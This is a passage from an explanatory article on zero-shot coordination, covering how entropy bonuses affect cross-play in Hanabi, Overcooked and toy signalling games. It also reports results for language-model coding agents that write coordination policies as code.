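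The appendix also shows that the critic can undo the effect of the bonus. With a coefficient of 0.05 and $\lambda = 0.9$ in generalized advantage estimation, the cross-play score was 24.48. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which relies more on the critic, the self-play score stayed at 24.43 but the cross-play score fell to 7.94. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critic may favor one of several equivalent actions and push the actor towards it. At $\lambda = 1$, where the estimates are noisiest, both scores were 14.96, so the agents were compatible but much weaker.

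Agents without memory needed a much higher coefficient to become compatible across runs. In Overcooked, cross-play could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, whereas the earlier studies that Forkel and colleagues know of used at most 0.1. Experimenters who choose the coefficient by self-play return alone could easily miss this benefit, because in Hanabi the lower value looks slightly better by that measure.

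### Where a strong bonus fails

A game about a cat and a dog shows how too much randomness can rule out a good solution. Alice sees one of the two animals. She can switch a light on or leave it off without penalty, show Bob the animal for a penalty, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then either guesses the animal, earning 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or ends the game for a reward of 1. Each of the two codes for signalling the animal with the light earns 10 in self-play, but agents using different codes earn −10 together. If the penalty for showing the animal is 3, the best symmetric policy is to show it, which gives a return of 7.

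Agents trained on this version with coefficients between 8.1 and 8.5 learned to show the animal and guess correctly when they took their most probable actions. During training at 8.3, Bob guesses correctly only about 70% of the time after seeing the animal, guesses wrong 6% of the time, and otherwise bails out, for an average reward of 6.6. Showing him the animal is therefore worth 3.6 to Alice, well above the 1 she gets for bailing out.

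If showing the animal reduces the reward by 8, it should still be the best symmetric choice, with a return of 2. But with the same unreliable Bob, the return is −1.4, so Alice learns to bail out. Taking the most probable action afterwards doesn't help, because Alice's most probable action is now to bail out. Lower coefficients make Bob more reliable, but then the agents invent incompatible light codes. Forkel and colleagues found no coefficient that gave the best symmetric policy.

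A similar problem occurs in the lever game. A strong entropy bonus stops agents from breaking the symmetry between equivalent options, but it doesn't lead them to the option that has no equivalent. When partners choose almost evenly, the 0.9 lever earns less than each of the others, so the nine full-paying levers stay tied for first place, and agents that choose among them earn 0.11 on average. Forkel and colleagues give a three-option version in which matching on A or B pays 3 and matching on C pays 2. Strong entropy regularization followed by greedification earns 1.5 there, although always choosing C would earn 2.

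In the cooperative card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents learned almost nothing. A more moderate entropy bonus still helped. Chirra and colleagues report a cross-play score of 4.1 for IPPO with high entropy, compared with 1.6 for ordinary IPPO and 4.8 for Other-Play.

### Language models that write the policies

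In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues gave large language models a description of the game's rules and asked them to write a policy as computer code, instead of training a network on the game. The models worked as coding agents, with tools for editing files, running programs and testing their code.

The coding agents were instructed to write policies that would do well with independently written partners. Each model produced six policies in isolated sessions of up to two hours each, with differently worded prompts. An agent could test its policy only in self-play and had no access to the internet, the simulator's source code or the other sessions. The finished programs then played 1,024 games per pairing without further help from the language model.

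The table shows average cross-play returns in six Overcooked kitchens where the cooks see only part of the room. The column for earlier methods gives the best result in each kitchen among Other-Play, varied starting situations, and three methods that train with a population of partners.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
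| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The coding agents won by a wide margin in every kitchen, and in most kitchens their cross-play returns were close to their self-play returns. In Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play. Programs from different models also worked together. Across the environments, the best mixed pairs combined GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

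In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, one cook knows the recipe and can press a button that shows it to the other cook, for a penalty of 5. This is the Overcooked equivalent of showing Bob the animal, because the game fixes what the display means. In the code of one GPT-6 Astra program, the informed cook presses the button when a new batch has to start or when its partner adds a wrong ingredient, and it adjusts the timing to the partner's pace. In the Test-time kitchens, where no signal has a fixed meaning, programs track how a partner responds and change their behavior if a convention isn't working.

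An earlier generation of models did much worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested them on nine small games, including a version of the cat and dog game where showing the animal guarantees a return of 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each model's written explanation called its own code the usual or natural one. Adding a short set of written coordination principles to every prompt led the models to choose the safe option consistently. More capable models weren't always better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

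Part of the improvement comes from newer models, and more comes from testing and revising the code. Revision raised cross-play above the first attempt's in all 30 comparisons that Chirra and colleagues made. The objective also mattered. When they asked the models to maximize self-play return instead, the more capable models earned more in self-play but had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play, much like ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

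The sessions were separate, but the models were not strangers like the players in the lever game. Policies from one model share everything it learned before the experiment, and different models learn from overlapping text. Chirra and colleagues therefore checked what the models knew about the benchmark. Both Claude models they questioned could name all six kitchens, while GPT-6 Astra could name none and still beat every earlier method. The coding agents also did well in two new kitchens. In one, IPPO scored 80 in self-play and 36 in cross-play, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80 and 75. Memorized solutions are thus an unlikely explanation. A shared sense of what actions usually mean may well have helped, but the study can't measure how much.

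### Compatible with whom?

The ranking reversed in Hanabi, at least when agents from different runs of the same method were paired. Chirra and colleagues also paired the agents with bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows written conventions popular among human players.

| Two-player Hanabi agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With the human-convention bot |
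|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 code | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 code, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| IPPO guided by GPT-6 Astra code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy training made IPPO agents almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they scored two points lower than ordinary IPPO agents when paired with bots trained on human games. The high-entropy runs all reach the same solution, but people play a different one, and nothing in the rules of Hanabi would lead a learner to it. A written description of the conventions can help. It raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the convention bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy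 of itself.

The last row of the table combines the two approaches. Chirra and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a policy that follows the conventions, then trained a network with high-entropy IPPO and an added penalty,

$$-0.2\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{code}} \mid h),$$

where $a_{\text{code}}$ is the action the written policy would take after history $h$. The penalty steers every run towards the same convention, and self-play refines it. The resulting agents nearly matched the best IPPO scores in self-play and between runs, and had the highest scores with both kinds of human-like partner. In four- and five-player games the network kept its advantage in self-play, but with the convention bot it scored slightly below the code that had guided it.
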